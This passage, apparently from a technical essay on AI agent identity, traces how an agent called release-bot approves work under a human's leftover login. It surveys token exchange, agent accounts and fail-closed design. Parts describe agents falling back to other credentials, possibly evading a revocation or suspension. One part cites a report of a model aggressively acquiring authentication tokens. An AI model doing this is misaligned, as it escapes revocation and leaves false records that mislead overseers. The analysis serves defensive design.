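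At Alice's company, that could make the operator of release-bot's machine liable for any action that starts there. Customers whose systems broke would not have to prove carelessness, but they would still have to show that the approval came from that machine, and GitHub's record shows Alice as the approver.

Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, propose changing the agent's legal identity. They distinguish "thin" identity, which ties every action of an AI to a human principal, from "thick" identity, which separates AI agents into lasting units with coherent goals. Thin identity matters most for release-bot. Arbel and colleagues compare it to the checks banks make on their customers, and point out that it identifies the person whose conduct a court should examine but doesn't decide whether a human is liable.

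Their solution is the "A-corp", a company that AI agents run and humans own. It would work like this:

1. Identifiable people set up the A-corp, which can hold property, make contracts and be sued in its own name.
2. The owners give a digital certificate to an AI that manages the A-corp.
3. The manager gives other AI agents limited permission to act for the A-corp.
4. Each action for the A-corp carries the certificate, so anyone affected can trace it to the A-corp and its owners.

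The owners could be held responsible for harm they could reasonably have prevented. The A-corp's own money would also be at risk, and Arbel and colleagues expect this to give the agents that run it a reason to obey the law. They argue that liability for humans alone is too weak, because owners often can't predict or monitor what an agent will do.

That second argument depends on agents having stable goals and responding to the loss of money as companies do, which is much less certain than the need to trace an action to a person. In an older objection, the legal scholar Lynn LoPucki, whom Arbel and colleagues cite as an opponent, has argued for banning software from running companies because companies run this way would mostly be useful for crime.

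Credential fallback exposes a more practical weakness. Under the proposal, an action without the certificate is not legally an action of the A-corp. If release-bot belonged to an A-corp and lost access to its certificate, it could still approve the pull request with Alice's token as long as GitHub accepted the token alone. The approval would then be traced to Alice, and the A-corp's owners could say that their company had done nothing. Arbel and colleagues don't expect voluntary adoption to be enough and discuss legal mandates. To prevent this case, a mandate would have to cover the services that receive agents' requests as well as the agents' owners.

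## How can a record name both the person and the agent?

An A-corp's certificate would connect an action to the company's owners only if the service requested it. A token that names both an agent and the person it is working for depends on the same condition, but it doesn't require a new kind of company. The agent presents the token, and a service that reads both names can log both. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, 2020), which engineers usually call RFC 8693, sets out the internet standard for such tokens.

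### Impersonation and delegation

OAuth is a family of standards for giving a program limited access to someone's account. In a token exchange, the program sends one or more tokens to an authorisation server, which checks them and issues a new one. The new token can let the program either impersonate the person or act as their delegate.

With impersonation, release-bot receives some of Alice's rights, and a service that accepts the token can't distinguish release-bot from Alice. The standard allows strict limits on the token, such as a one-minute lifetime or a single use. These limits reduce the damage release-bot could do, but the log still has only Alice's name. With delegation, release-bot keeps its own identity, and the token identifies it to the service as Alice's representative.

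A team can adopt the standard and still end up with impersonation. Every exchange request must include a subject token, which represents the person, but the actor token, which represents the agent, is optional. Jones and colleagues omit the actor token from their example of impersonation and note that delegation is then impossible. Even if release-bot sends both tokens, the server may issue a new token that doesn't name both the person and the agent. To find out what the logs can show, an engineer therefore needs to inspect a token the server has issued.

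### A token with two names

Suppose Alice has agreed that release-bot may publish version 2.4 on the company's download site on Tuesday evening. The combined token could contain the following:

```json
{
  "iss": "company-login",
  "aud": "download-site",
  "exp": 1791317400,
  "scope": "publish:v2.4",
  "sub": "alice",
  "act": { "sub": "release-bot" }
}
```

Each line is a claim, a piece of information that the issuing server certifies. The subject ("sub") is Alice, whose authority release-bot is using, and the actor ("act") is release-bot. The other claims identify the server that issued the token, the service that should accept it, its expiry time (8.10 pm on Tuesday, in seconds since the start of 1970) and the permitted action. The server signs the token, so release-bot can't change a name without invalidating the signature.

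release-bot would obtain and use the token like this:

1. Alice signs in to the company's login service and agrees to the publication. The service issues a subject token with a "may_act" claim, which identifies release-bot as a program that may act for her.
2. release-bot authenticates with its own credential and obtains an actor token.
3. release-bot sends both tokens to the login service and asks for permission to publish version 2.4 on the download site.
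4. The login service checks both tokens, confirms that the may_act claim matches release-bot, and issues the combined token.
5. The download site checks the signature, the intended recipient and the expiry time. It then checks that Alice may publish and that release-bot may represent her.
6. The site publishes the version and logs both names.

The standard defines the exchange and the claims, but the company has to build the logging itself. The same publication could produce either of these entries:

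```text
Impersonation:  Tue 20:02  publish v2.4  user=alice
Delegation:     Tue 20:02  publish v2.4  user=alice  actor=release-bot
```

If the new version breaks something, only the second entry identifies the program that the engineer on call needs to stop. South describes entries like the first as a "black hole for accountability" and recommends that the component that checks each request record both the person and the specific agent instance.

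A repository that received combined tokens could also use the second name to check approvals, refusing any where the subject or the actor wrote the change. It would then refuse release-bot's approval on Alice's behalf, because release-bot wrote the change.

Release-bot holds Alice's subject token between the first and third steps, so the token needs protection. In an example by Jones and colleagues, only the authorisation server should accept it. If the download site also accepted it, release-bot could skip the exchange and publish as Alice.

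*A Gateway Architecture for Enterprise MCP Authentication* (2026) describes a similar exchange for agents that reach company tools through a gateway, a component that checks requests before passing them on. The most common misconfiguration there also concerns the token's intended recipient. The user's first token is for the agent's application, but a team may mistakenly set the server to expect a token for the gateway, where the agent will use the second token.

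Withdrawing consent is harder than giving it because, under the standard, an exchange is a one-time event that does not tightly link the old and new tokens. If Alice changes her mind at 8.05 pm and the login service revokes her subject token, the combined token may still work until 8.10 pm. A short lifetime limits this problem without requiring the download site to check with the login service each time.

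### The simpler design: an agent account with a sponsor

When release-bot starts on a schedule at night, no one has asked for that particular run. A token with Alice as its subject would overstate her part in it. The company can instead let release-bot act under its own account and record who is responsible for it:

```text
Agent account:  Tue 20:02  publish v2.4  user=release-bot
                sponsor=alice  task=release-2.4  session=7f3a
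```

The sponsor is the person responsible for the agent, the task is the reason it was running, and the session identifier can be used to find its transcript. Many services have no fields for these details, so the company can keep them in its own records and match them to the service's log by request identifier.

The software that starts release-bot should write these details, because release-bot could otherwise enter any name. It should also save the sponsor's name at the time of each run, since Alice may later change jobs. South describes a draft extension to SCIM, a standard that companies use to create and remove user accounts automatically. The extension would give each agent an entry with its own owners.

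*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) warns against treating agents as ordinary service accounts, which often have long-lived credentials and permissions that nobody reviews. Agents make this riskier because they choose their actions based on inputs their developers never saw. The paper recommends giving the agent a short-lived identity, plus a token that names the person, task, permitted tools and expiry time. This is good advice for sensitive tasks, but the objection is partly to careless administration, since a company can also give release-bot's account short-lived tokens and few permissions.

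The choice affects who can get release-bot to do what. As before, let R be the set of actions that a principal may perform, and let T be the actions that the task needs. If the download site checks both parties' permissions as well as the scope, a combined token allows at most

R(Alice) ∩ R(release-bot) ∩ T.

Suppose Alice may publish and delete versions, while release-bot may publish versions and upload test results. The current task allows release-bot only to publish version 2.4. But if release-bot acts under its own account, it can use all its permissions, no matter who asked. An engineer who isn't allowed to publish could then have release-bot do it, unless the software checks the engineer's permissions first.

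| | Combined token | Agent account with a sponsor |
|---|---|---|
| Permissions | Limited by the person's rights and the task | Whatever the account permits, unless other software adds limits |
| Attribution | Both names arrive with the request, under the login service's signature | The service logs the agent, and the company's records identify the person |
| Effort | The login service must issue the token, and each receiving service must understand it | The company needs a separate account and a reliable register |
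| Best suited to | A task that a person has requested | A scheduled run, or a service that accepts only ordinary accounts |

AWS's *Agent identity and permission management* supports this comparison of effort. It places a dedicated role for each agent at the second of five maturity levels, and tokens that carry the user's details at the fourth. For release-bot, the company could start with the simpler design on GitHub and use combined tokens for requested tasks on services it runs itself.

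### Keeping agents out of people's accounts

Under AWS's *AGENTSEC03-BP02 Separate agent and human user permission*, an agent should have an identity distinct from any person's and should not inherit a person's permissions. A company could meet the first requirement but fail the second by giving release-bot its own role and copying all of Alice's permissions into it.

AWS advises a separate role for each type of agent, with a recognisable name and a tag that marks it as an agent. The tag alone is not enough for searching the logs, because some kinds of event don't include it. AWS also recommends an organisation-wide rule that prevents any principal tagged as an agent from taking on a role meant for people.

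That rule would stop release-bot from using its own role to switch to Alice's. It probably wouldn't stop release-bot from using a login that Alice had left behind, because the request would then reach AWS under Alice's identity, without the agent tag. Removing people's logins from agents' machines is still necessary.

When an agent works for a user, AWS recommends passing along the user's identity as signed claims instead of letting the agent take on the user's role. Taking on the role gives the agent all the user's permissions for that session and makes the log ambiguous. AWS sells a service for this, AgentCore Identity, which checks the user's token and issues a new one that identifies both the user and the agent. It therefore has a commercial interest in the advice, but the case for separate identities doesn't depend on the product.

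### Why a shared bot account only moves the problem

Suppose the company adds agents for testing and documentation and lets all three agents use an account called company-bot. Nobody will mistake their work for Alice's. But if one of them deletes a file, the log can't show which one did it, just as it couldn't show whether Alice or release-bot had acted when both used her account.

The shared account also needs every permission that any of its agents needs, so the documentation agent can publish software. If the testing agent misbehaves, revoking the shared credential stops the other two as well. AWS lists shared accounts as a common mistake because they make incidents harder to investigate.

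*AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) cites figures from another source showing that only 21.9% of organisations treated agents as principals in their own right, and 45.6% ran them on shared keys. Because the figures are second-hand, they are better evidence that sharing is widespread than of its exact extent.

Separate accounts for each type of agent may still be too coarse. If two copies of release-bot run at once and one publishes the wrong file, the account name won't identify which copy did it. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* recommends identifiers that distinguish individual instances. A session identifier or a short-lived credential for each copy can do this, so the company doesn't need a permanent account for every run.

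### What else should the record contain?

Two names may not be enough when one program chooses an action and another carries it out. Besanson (2026), in *SARC*, a proposed design for controlling agents while they run, would attach six pieces of information to every entry in the agent system's own record:

| Field | Example for version 2.4 |
|---|---|
| Chain of principals and agents | Alice, then release-bot |
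| Agent that chose the action | release-bot |
| Agent that started the tool | release-bot |
| Tool | The company's upload program |
| Authority at that moment | Publish version 2.4 |
| Rules checked, with results | Approval still valid: yes |

The last field could show an investigator whether the software checked the approval or skipped the check. But the list has no separate field for the credential or the account that the receiving service recognised. On the night of the false approval, such a record could correctly name release-bot while GitHub recorded Alice, and an investigator couldn't tell from either record why they differed. A team that adopts these fields should add one for the recognised account.

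Besanson tested a prototype on a simulated purchasing task with 50 random seeds. The test measured how well the design enforced rules, so it doesn't show whether investigators would identify the right actor more often. The fields are a sensible checklist, but there is no evidence yet of how well they work in real incidents.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), which had more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, gives broader support to the same aim. A companion report on agents lists ten principles, including "traceable identity", which means that an organisation can trace each action to a particular agent, the party it was working for and the permission it had.

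Under the principle, an agent should have a unique, verifiable identifier and credentials that are limited in scope, expire, and can't be passed on by the agent. Alice's leftover login identifies a person, permits almost everything she can do and may remain valid for months. The report says developers should design the delegation process and deployers should manage the credentials. Organisations also need a policy for agents that keep running after the user's session ends.

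The principle isn't a legal requirement, and the report mostly describes current practice rather than testing it. But it shows that separating agents' identities from people's has support well beyond the companies that sell identity products.

### Where the second name gets lost

A service that understands only ordinary tokens may read "sub", find Alice, and ignore "act". Its log will then look as if release-bot had used her login. McGuinness (2026) notes in *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* that existing specifications don't define a consistent way to represent the actor across token types, or a way for servers to signal that they support the claim. The team therefore has to test each service by sending a request and reading the log entry.

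AWS describes a custom design for Cognito, its login service, that puts the names the other way round. The agent is the subject, and a separate claim called "onBehalfOf" identifies the user. A service that reads only the subject would log release-bot, which is better for attribution. But it would miss the information it needs to apply Alice's permissions, so release-bot might be able to do things that she can't.

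If an older service can't read the combined token, a gateway can read it, log both names, and send the service a credential it accepts. The service will still log only that credential's owner, so the gateway should use an agent account instead of Alice's.

Agents that operate a web browser are harder to identify, because they may click buttons in a session where the person is already logged in. South considers it nearly impossible to distinguish their actions from the user's. OpenAI's ChatGPT agent adds a cryptographic signature to its web requests. The login identifies only the user, but a website can also identify the agent if it checks the signature.

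#### Chains of several agents

Suppose release-bot asks a second agent, upload-bot, to transfer the files. Under the standard, one actor claim can contain another, so the record can name upload-bot as the current actor and release-bot as the earlier one. But a service must base its access decision only on the main claims and the current actor. Earlier actors are listed only for information, so the download site must not use distrust of release-bot as a reason to refuse the request.

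Recording the chain doesn't reduce anyone's permissions either. *Bounded Agents* (2026) points out that the standard doesn't require the infrastructure to calculate and enforce a narrower scope at each step. release-bot can ask for a narrower token for upload-bot, but a careless design could pass on all of release-bot's permissions. Even a narrow set of permissions can be dangerous in combination. An agent allowed to read documents and send email could send a confidential document to an outsider.

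Besanson's solution is to limit each agent to the permissions shared by everyone before it in the chain:

A(k) = R(p₀) ∩ R(p₁) ∩ … ∩ R(pₖ)

Here p₀ is the person, and pₖ is the agent k steps later. Adding an agent can only leave A unchanged or make it smaller. This works if every service enforces A, but a service that checks only upload-bot's own permissions would bypass it.

The history of who acted can also be lost. In the gateway design, every exchange adds another actor, so the trail is complete as long as one login service controls all the steps. *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) explains that the standard has no common rules for preserving and validating the trail across successive exchanges. *HDP* (2026) proposes a separate record that travels with the task. Each agent adds an entry, and anyone with the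 right keys could check the record offline. Either approach would need support from the services along the way.

#### Logs in different organisations

If release-bot orders storage from a supplier, the supplier's log may contain a customer number while the company's log contains Alice's name and a session identifier. Without a shared reference, nobody can reliably match the entries. AWS recommends passing a correlation identifier between agents, but an outside supplier has to agree to store it and provide it after an incident.

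The standards work doesn't yet solve this. *DAAP* (Kumar, 2026) proposes rules for delegation to agents but leaves the systems that store audit records to other specifications. Using one identifier everywhere could also threaten privacy. South warns that the traceability an investigator needs could let companies build detailed profiles of a person across services. Instead, the supplier could store a separate reference for each order, which the company can match to Alice without giving the supplier her name.

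#### Did Alice intend this action?

A correct combined token shows that the login service allowed release-bot to act for Alice within a certain scope, but not that she intended what release-bot did. She may have agreed to version 2.4 thinking it contained only a small fix, or release-bot may have uploaded the wrong file under the right version number.

The gap widens when the instruction is informal. If Alice writes "get the release out tonight", the agent has to interpret what she has authorised, and a login service may then issue a token with a precise scope based on that interpretation. The token makes her consent look more exact than it was. *HDP* identifies the lack of a link to a specific human authorisation as a limitation of RFC 8693.

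Blackburn, Hines and colleagues (2026) make a similar point about payments in *Provable Authority*, where an agent can produce a valid signature on details that differ from those a person approved. They work for ChainIT, which sells a system to address this, but the point is true of digital signatures in general. Like the SUDP design, their system binds a person's approval to the exact transaction, so changing the recipient or amount invalidates the approval.

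Google's Agent Payments Protocol uses signed "mandates" for the same purpose. According to South, the user signs one mandate giving a general instruction, then a second approving a specific purchase. For purchases authorised in advance, the agent can create the second mandate itself if the purchase exactly meets the conditions of the first. The record then shows that the purchase matched Alice's instruction, but not that she saw the purchase.

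### Which parts are ready to use?

RFC 8693 is a published standard from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF). Most of the work to adapt it for agents is still in Internet-Drafts, which are working documents that their authors can change, replace or abandon.

The most advanced effort began with *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026). An IETF working group on the identity of software workloads has adopted it, which means the group has agreed to work on the text but not that it has approved a standard. By 9 September 2026, a successor called draft-ietf-wimse-aims had replaced it. The July version, IETF's *AI-Auth* (2026), aimed to apply existing standards to agents and identify gaps without defining new protocols. In April, Otsuka and colleagues had found that important security questions were unresolved.

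Xue (2026), in *AI Agent Authorization Integration Framework*, proposes combining delegation through several agents with evidence of the user's consent. That could narrow the gap between a valid token and Alice's intention, but it is an individual proposal. The position of the main documents is as follows:

| Document | Status | What it offers |
|---|---|---|
| Jones and colleagues | Published standard since January 2020 | Tokens that name a person and an agent |
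| Kasselman and colleagues | Adopted by a working group, then replaced by a successor draft | A framework for applying existing standards to agents |
| McGuinness | Individual draft, due to expire on 1 November 2026 | Consistent actor claims |
| Prasad and colleagues | Individual draft, due to expire on 17 December 2026 | Rules for checking a chain of agents |
| Xue | Individual draft of July 2026 | Delegation with evidence of consent |
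| Kumar | Individual draft, due to expire on 3 March 2027 | Delegation with limited permissions |

NIST's work is at an earlier stage. Its National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence has published a concept paper on identity and authorisation for software and AI agents. Its Center for AI Standards and Innovation launched an initiative on agent standards in February 2026. Otsuka and colleagues reported in April that the concept paper covered five areas but gave no implementation guidance. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus* mentioned both projects in July but did not mention a finished NIST standard for agent identity.

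Companies can already buy products that give agents their own identities. Besides AWS's service, Google Cloud gives each agent a principal and ties its credentials to the environment where it runs, so that another program can't reuse them elsewhere. Microsoft's Entra Agent ID lets companies manage agents much as they manage staff accounts. South found that such products had limited ability to work together. A company that uses one of them may record both the person and the agent in its own logs but still lose one of the names when release-bot contacts an outside service.

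## Should an agent stop when its own credential fails?

Even a token that correctly names both Alice and release-bot will sometimes expire or fail. The team then has to decide whether release-bot should stop or carry on with another login. The argument for stopping, or failing closed, rests on these premises:

1. Someone may have withdrawn the credential deliberately, and the agent often can't tell this from a breakdown.
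2. The substitute usually carries permissions that somebody chose for different work.
3. Using another principal's credential creates a false record that is hard to correct later.
4. People notice a stop and repair its cause, whereas a silent fallback hides the fault.

If these premises hold, an agent should by default stop the affected action instead of performing it as someone else. It can still do other work with valid credentials. But each premise has exceptions, and stopping can also do harm.

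### Can an agent tell a refusal from a breakdown?

An error code seldom shows why a credential failed. The troubleshooting table in CNOE's *GitHub App Authentication for the GitHub Agent* (2026), the documentation for an open-source agent, lists a wrong App ID or private key as the cause of a 401 error, missing permissions as the cause of a 403, and a wrong installation ID as the cause of a 404. But one request also returns a 403 because it doesn't support App tokens. When this agent can't refresh its token, it tries again on the next call and then uses a personal access token if it has one.

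Faults at the service can also look like refusals. GitHub's *Intermittent errors with app installation token authentication* (2026) reports that on 23 May a faulty caching component made an average of 2.3% of authentication requests with App tokens fail over about 13 hours. A reply in the Cursor forum thread *Cloud Agents cannot load default branch during environment setup* describes a known issue in which an agent's token can get the wrong permissions, and GitHub then returns a 401 or 403.

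A deliberate refusal can produce the same codes. On 6 May 2026, GitHub suspended the organisation account of Molecule AI, a software company that runs a fleet of AI agents. Molecule AI's *fix(personas): sweep stale GitHub references in agent-facing prompts* (2026) reports that agents with outdated instructions kept trying GitHub and received 401 or 403 errors. The company's *Incident* (2026) records that the organisation's old web addresses returned a 404. The suspension could therefore look like a mistyped address.

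This premise is weakest for ordinary expiry. release-bot's token expired on schedule, and its software could have checked the expiry time and requested a new token. But an expiry date can also be set in advance to end access deliberately, for example when a contractor's agent should have access only until Friday.

An agent that falls back to another credential after every failure bypasses every deliberate refusal, however rare those may be, so nobody can shut it out by revoking its credential. Infosecurity Magazine argues that a blocked request shouldn't lead to another route unless the change is visible and governed. A team also shouldn't let the model decide whether to switch routes, because NDTV's *Anthropic's Sabotage Report Flags Cases Of Chemical Weapon Development, Deception* reports that Anthropic observed "aggressive acquisition of authentication tokens" by Claude Opus 4.6 in an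 internal pilot.

### The confused deputy

A program that can use two sets of permissions may apply the wrong one even when its code works as intended. Hardy, in *The Confused Deputy* (1988), describes how this happened at Tymshare, a company that sold computer time. Its customers used a compiler, a program that translates source code into instructions a computer can run:

1. A customer running the compiler could name a file to receive debugging output.
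2. Tymshare had also given the compiler permission to write in its own directory, where it kept usage statistics.
3. The company's billing file was in the same directory.
4. A customer named the billing file as the place for the debugging output.
5. The operating system saw that the compiler could write there and let it overwrite the file.

The customer had no right to change the billing file, but the compiler did. Hardy attributes the problem to the compiler having authority from two sources and no way to specify which one to use. It was meant to write the debugging output with the customer's authority, in which case the request would have failed.

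Tymshare first added a command for switching between the two authorities, but some programs soon needed more than two. Hardy preferred capabilities, which are unforgeable references that identify an object and permit its use. The compiler would have held one for the statistics file and received another from the customer for the output file, so it couldn't have mixed them up. Rajani, Garg and Rezk later proved in *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks* that capabilities differ fundamentally from ordinary access control.

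The review command on release-bot's machine identified the pull request but not whose authority to use, so gh used the only login it found. This differs from Hardy's case in two ways. Nobody had given release-bot any right to use Alice's authority, while the compiler was entitled to both of its authorities. Also, an empty variable was enough to cause the fallback, without a misleading file name like the one a customer supplied at Tymshare.

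Hardy's remedy would prevent the accidental choice, because the script would have to specify a credential. It wouldn't stop an agent that searches the machine, finds Alice's token and specifies it.

Alice's login also permits far more than release-bot needs. Saltzer and Schroeder advise that every program should run with the fewest privileges its job requires, mainly to limit the damage from an accident or error. At PocketOS, a token created for managing web domains could delete a production database. But if Alice had left a token that could only read one public repository, falling back to it could do little damage, although her name would still appear in the log.

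### Can someone correct the record later?

A team might accept false entries if it could reliably find and correct them. Saltzer and Schroeder discuss a similar idea called compromise recording. Their example is a flimsy filing cabinet with an unbreakable padlock. A thief can get the papers only by damaging the cabinet, so the owner will know. They note that computer systems rarely use this approach because a breach usually causes no physical damage, and a clever attacker can undo the traces it leaves.

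release-bot is not an attacker and wouldn't cover its tracks. But its fallback damages nothing either, and the resulting entry looks like any other review by Alice. Someone has to suspect the entry before anyone can correct it. By then, the change may have reached customers, and an auditor may have copied the approval into a report.

The premise fails when the replacement credential belongs to the same account, because the name in the log stays correct. It also matters little for actions that nobody will rely on, such as reading a public page. If release-bot reported the switch immediately, Alice could comment on the pull request the next morning. This would help future readers, but the merge would already have happened based on her supposed approval.

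### Do people notice a stop?

Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of fail-safe defaults, which they credit to E. Glaser in 1965, is to "base access decisions on permission rather than exclusion", so a system should refuse access unless it finds a reason to allow it. A design mistake in such a system tends to shut out someone who should have access and who soon complains, while a mistake in a system that allows everything not specifically excluded tends to let the wrong person in, and nobody may notice.

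GitHub followed this principle on the night of the release, because Alice's account had permission to approve. The mistake happened earlier, when gh accepted the first login it found. Saltzer and Schroeder were writing about systems that grant access, but their reasoning about mistakes also applies to programs that request it. If release-bot could use only the credentials listed for its task, an expired token would make the job fail, and someone could investigate.

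Amazon has found similar problems with fallback in general. Its paper *Avoiding fallback in distributed systems* defines fallback as using a different mechanism to achieve the same result and explains why the company almost never uses it. Jacob Gabrielson, the engineer who wrote the paper, notes on his blog, A Nickel's Worth (2019), that he based it on an internal paper from 2006.

His main example is an outage from around 2001. Amazon's website took shipping speeds from caches, which are fast temporary stores, because direct queries would overload the supply chain database. If a cache failed, the web servers queried the database directly. This worked for months, until all the caches failed at about the same time. The servers then overwhelmed the database, which took down the whole website and halted Amazon's fulfilment centres worldwide. Without the fallback, the website would only have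 stopped showing shipping speeds.

That outage supports the claim about hidden faults. Teams rarely test their fallback code, and it may appear to work for a long time before the wrong combination of events makes it fail. But the outage involved load rather than identity, so it doesn't show that borrowing a login is harmful.

A stop is visible only if it reaches someone who can act on it. Molecule AI found that its agents' GitHub tokens expired after about 60 minutes and that the agents had no way to refresh them. The agents then filled one another's queues with messages about their retries, with up to 27 waiting for the marketing lead. A fallback isn't silent either if it alerts the engineer on call. That alert addresses the worry about hidden faults, but the record of who acted would still be false.

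### Molecule AI's spare token

The best-documented argument for a fallback is an outage at Molecule AI on 8 May 2026. The company's agents got their GitHub tokens from a central service, which stopped working because some of its settings were missing. Every agent workspace lost access at once, and nobody could review, merge or copy code for an hour or more. Molecule AI's *feat(workspace): add /configs/.github-token static-token fallback* proposes a way to keep working during such an outage.

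The agents' software already looks for a token in a temporary store, then asks the central service, then checks the environment variables. The proposal adds a file where an operator can manually put a personal access token. The software reads this file only when the other sources have failed, and it never saves that token in the temporary store. Once the central service recovers, the next request uses the normal token again.

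This design is careful in that it limits how long the fallback lasts, rejects an empty file, and is labeled a stopgap for use while someone repairs the service. An agent's security review found "no meaningful added risk" because the agents could already push code to every repository. The reviewer warned, however, that the token would never expire and recommended replacing it as soon as the outage ended.

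But the review covered only the damage that a compromised agent could do. It compared the spare GitHub token with the agents' access to Gitea, a different code-hosting service, where they pushed under their own identities. Every action taken with the GitHub token would appear under its owner's name. The agents could also write to the directory holding the file, so one that found another token could have put it there.

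The proposal doesn't specify whose account should issue the spare token. Molecule AI's earlier document, *molecule-ai-plugin-gh-identity* (2026), says that all the company's agents shared one personal access token belonging to the chief executive. GitHub therefore attributed every issue, pull request and comment to one person, "making audit impossible". If the operator had taken the spare token from the same account, that problem would have returned during the outage. With a token from a dedicated account, GitHub would not have attributed the agents' actions to a person, but it would still have recorded a different principal from the usual App.

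Molecule AI knew about the alternative, a token created for one purpose. On the day of the outage, Molecule AI's *[bug] [ci-config] Harness Replays* (2026) recommended such a token, "not the founder PAT", for another automated job. The fallback proposal has no such rule. Nobody had merged the proposal as of 9 May, so there is no evidence that the spare token was ever used in a false record. Later that month, the company was connecting each workspace to its own agent's Gitea credentials, as Molecule AI's *feat(provisioner): inject GIT_ASKPASS for env-driven HTTPS git auth* describes.

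The proposal also leaves out the fact that GitHub had suspended the company's organisation two days before the outage. The missing settings may fully explain the outage. But if the suspension was also blocking the agents, using another account would have evaded GitHub's decision, even if everyone involved believed they were repairing a fault.

Other projects have chosen to stop. PSModule's *GitHub App authentication* describes build and publishing jobs that use short-lived App tokens for certain GitHub operations. Those operations do not fall back to the general token that GitHub gives each job.

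### When stopping does harm

Suppose attackers are exploiting a flaw in the company's software, and release-bot's token fails just as it is about to publish the fix. Every hour of delay is certain to expose more customers, whereas using Alice's login might cause harm. Amazon notes that airports face a similar choice when their display boards fail. Although whiteboards are slow and prone to error, staff write flight details on them because passengers still have to find their gates.

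Stopping halfway can also be worse than finishing or never starting. If release-bot has updated two of three download servers when its token expires, customers will get different versions depending on which server they reach. Saltzer and Schroeder recognised the same difficulty in withdrawing access to a file while someone is using it. Letting the person finish may be unacceptable if the owner has just realised that the file is sensitive, but cutting them off immediately may severely disrupt their work.

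The company can plan ahead for half-finished operations. It can give release-bot a token that lasts for the whole operation, or arrange the steps so that customers see nothing new until all three servers are ready. It can also reserve a narrow permission for undoing the change. If the token still fails, release-bot should move to the safest state its remaining permissions allow and call for help. This still counts as failing closed because release-bot takes on no new authority.

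Frequent stops are also dangerous, though less directly. If an expired token wakes Alice three times in a week, she may give release-bot a permanent token with administrator rights. Its actions would still appear under the right name in the log, but any mistake could do much more damage. Saltzer and Schroeder include "psychological acceptability" among their principles because people apply protection correctly only if it is easy to use.

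At Molecule AI, a required check on the fallback proposal failed because another token was missing. Agents reported that no changes had merged for about five hours. They repeatedly asked for someone to supply the token, and one suggested that an administrator force the merge, as had happened with another change that night. A strict stopping rule is therefore safest where the normal credentials rarely fail. Molecule AI handled its 60-minute credential expiries by refreshing the same credential in the background, which removed the reason for many stops without changing the principal.

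Saltzer and Schroeder also describe their principles as warnings rather than absolute rules. A designer who departs from one should check that the resulting trouble is unimportant or accounted for. That is a fair test for a planned exception, but release-bot's fallback fails it because nobody decided to make an exception.

### What would a fallback have to be worth?

Let S be the cost of a stop, H the cost of a harmful fallback, and h the probability that a fallback causes that harm. A fallback costs h × H on average, so it is cheaper than stopping only if

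h < S ÷ H.

Suppose stopping delays a routine release until morning and costs $50, while a harmful fallback publishes a broken version and costs $40,000. Falling back is cheaper on average only if the chance of harm is below a threshold of 50 ÷ 40,000, or 1 in 800 (0.125%). If the release would fix a fault that attackers are already using, stopping might cost $20,000, which raises the threshold to 50%.

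These figures are only illustrative, but they show why people disagree. Two engineers may agree on the risk and still choose differently if one is thinking about a routine version number and the other about an attack.

The model charges nothing for a fallback that breaks nothing. But each one leaves a false entry that someone may have to investigate, and it makes Alice's genuine entries less reliable. If F is the average cost of the false record, the condition becomes

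h < (S − F) ÷ H.

| Cost of the false record | Threshold if a stop costs $50 | Threshold if a stop costs $20,000 |
|---|---|---|
| $0 | 0.125% (1 in 800) | 50% |
| $30 | 0.05% (1 in 2,000) | 49.9% |
| $50 | Fallback never pays | 49.9% |

For routine work, even a small cost for the record can decide the matter. For urgent work it hardly changes the result.

The team also has to know h, which is hard to estimate when harm is rare. If 100 fallbacks have caused no harm, h could still be about 3%. The team would need about 2,400 harmless fallbacks in a row to be 95% confident that h is below 0.125%, assuming that the cases are independent and equally risky. They probably aren't, because a fallback after a revoked permission is more dangerous than one after a routine expiry.

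A $50 stop may lead someone to repair the token the next day, whereas a silent fallback could continue for 30 nights. One stop would then be cheaper unless the risk of a $40,000 loss on each night were below 50 ÷ (30 × 40,000), or about 1 in 24,000. Falling back also saves the company the cost of the delay, but Alice may be blamed if something goes wrong.

Some actions, such as supplying a second person's approval, don't belong in the calculation because release-bot has no authority to take them, however expensive the delay. The model also compares only two choices. If a company could handle the attack through emergency access for $500, including the cost of waking an engineer, the fallback's expected cost would have to be below $500 instead of $20,000, and the threshold would fall from 50% to 1.25%.

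### Alternatives to borrowing a login

The alternatives differ in what they let release-bot do and whose name appears in the log.

| Course | Does it preserve attribution? | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Retry as release-bot | Yes | Doesn't help with a lasting fault or a refusal |
| Continue read-only | Yes, if release-bot reads with its own credential or needs none | Can't publish or approve |
| Save a draft for a person to submit | Yes, if the draft names release-bot as its source | Has to wait for a person |
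| Ask Alice for a fresh, specific grant | Yes, if the log shows release-bot as well as Alice, or release-bot's own account | Has to wait for Alice, who can authorise only what she has the right to authorise |
| Use emergency access | Yes, if the record names the agent and the person who opened the access | Needs preparation and a later review |
| Use Alice's login and print a warning | No | The service still records only Alice |

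**Retrying** is the natural first step when a fault may be temporary. If each request failed independently at the 2.3% average of GitHub's May incident, a request and its retry would both fail about once in 1,900 times. Real failures often persist, so the agent needs a limit on its retries. Amazon tracks how often its systems retry and alerts its teams when the rate is high. It also sends credentials to its servers early and keeps them valid for many hours, so a short disruption doesn't interrupt the servers' work.

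Reading is safer than writing, but if release-bot reads a confidential file using Alice's login, the log will wrongly attribute the access to Alice, and release-bot may see something it shouldn't. Without her login, it can still run tests on files it already has or collect public information that doesn't require logging in.

**A draft** suits work that can wait a few hours. release-bot could prepare a pull request on its machine for Alice to read and submit in the morning. GitHub would name her as the author, so the description should explain that release-bot wrote the change. Bob would then have to approve it. release-bot can't prepare an approval this way, because an approval's value comes from the reviewer having read the code.

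A new grant should cover one operation and expire soon. Alice could temporarily allow release-bot's own account to publish version 2.4, or issue a token that names them both. If she replies "go ahead" and release-bot uses her leftover login, she has consented, but the publication log will still wrongly list her as the publisher.

**Emergency access**, often called break-glass access, is a separate, time-limited and specially logged way to act when normal access is unavailable. Cryptosmith's *Security Design Principles* illustrates fail-safe defaults with a shop's alarmed emergency exit, which people can't use to enter and may use to leave only in an emergency.

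For the urgent correction, it could work like this:

1. release-bot reports that its token has failed and describes the operation it needs to finish.
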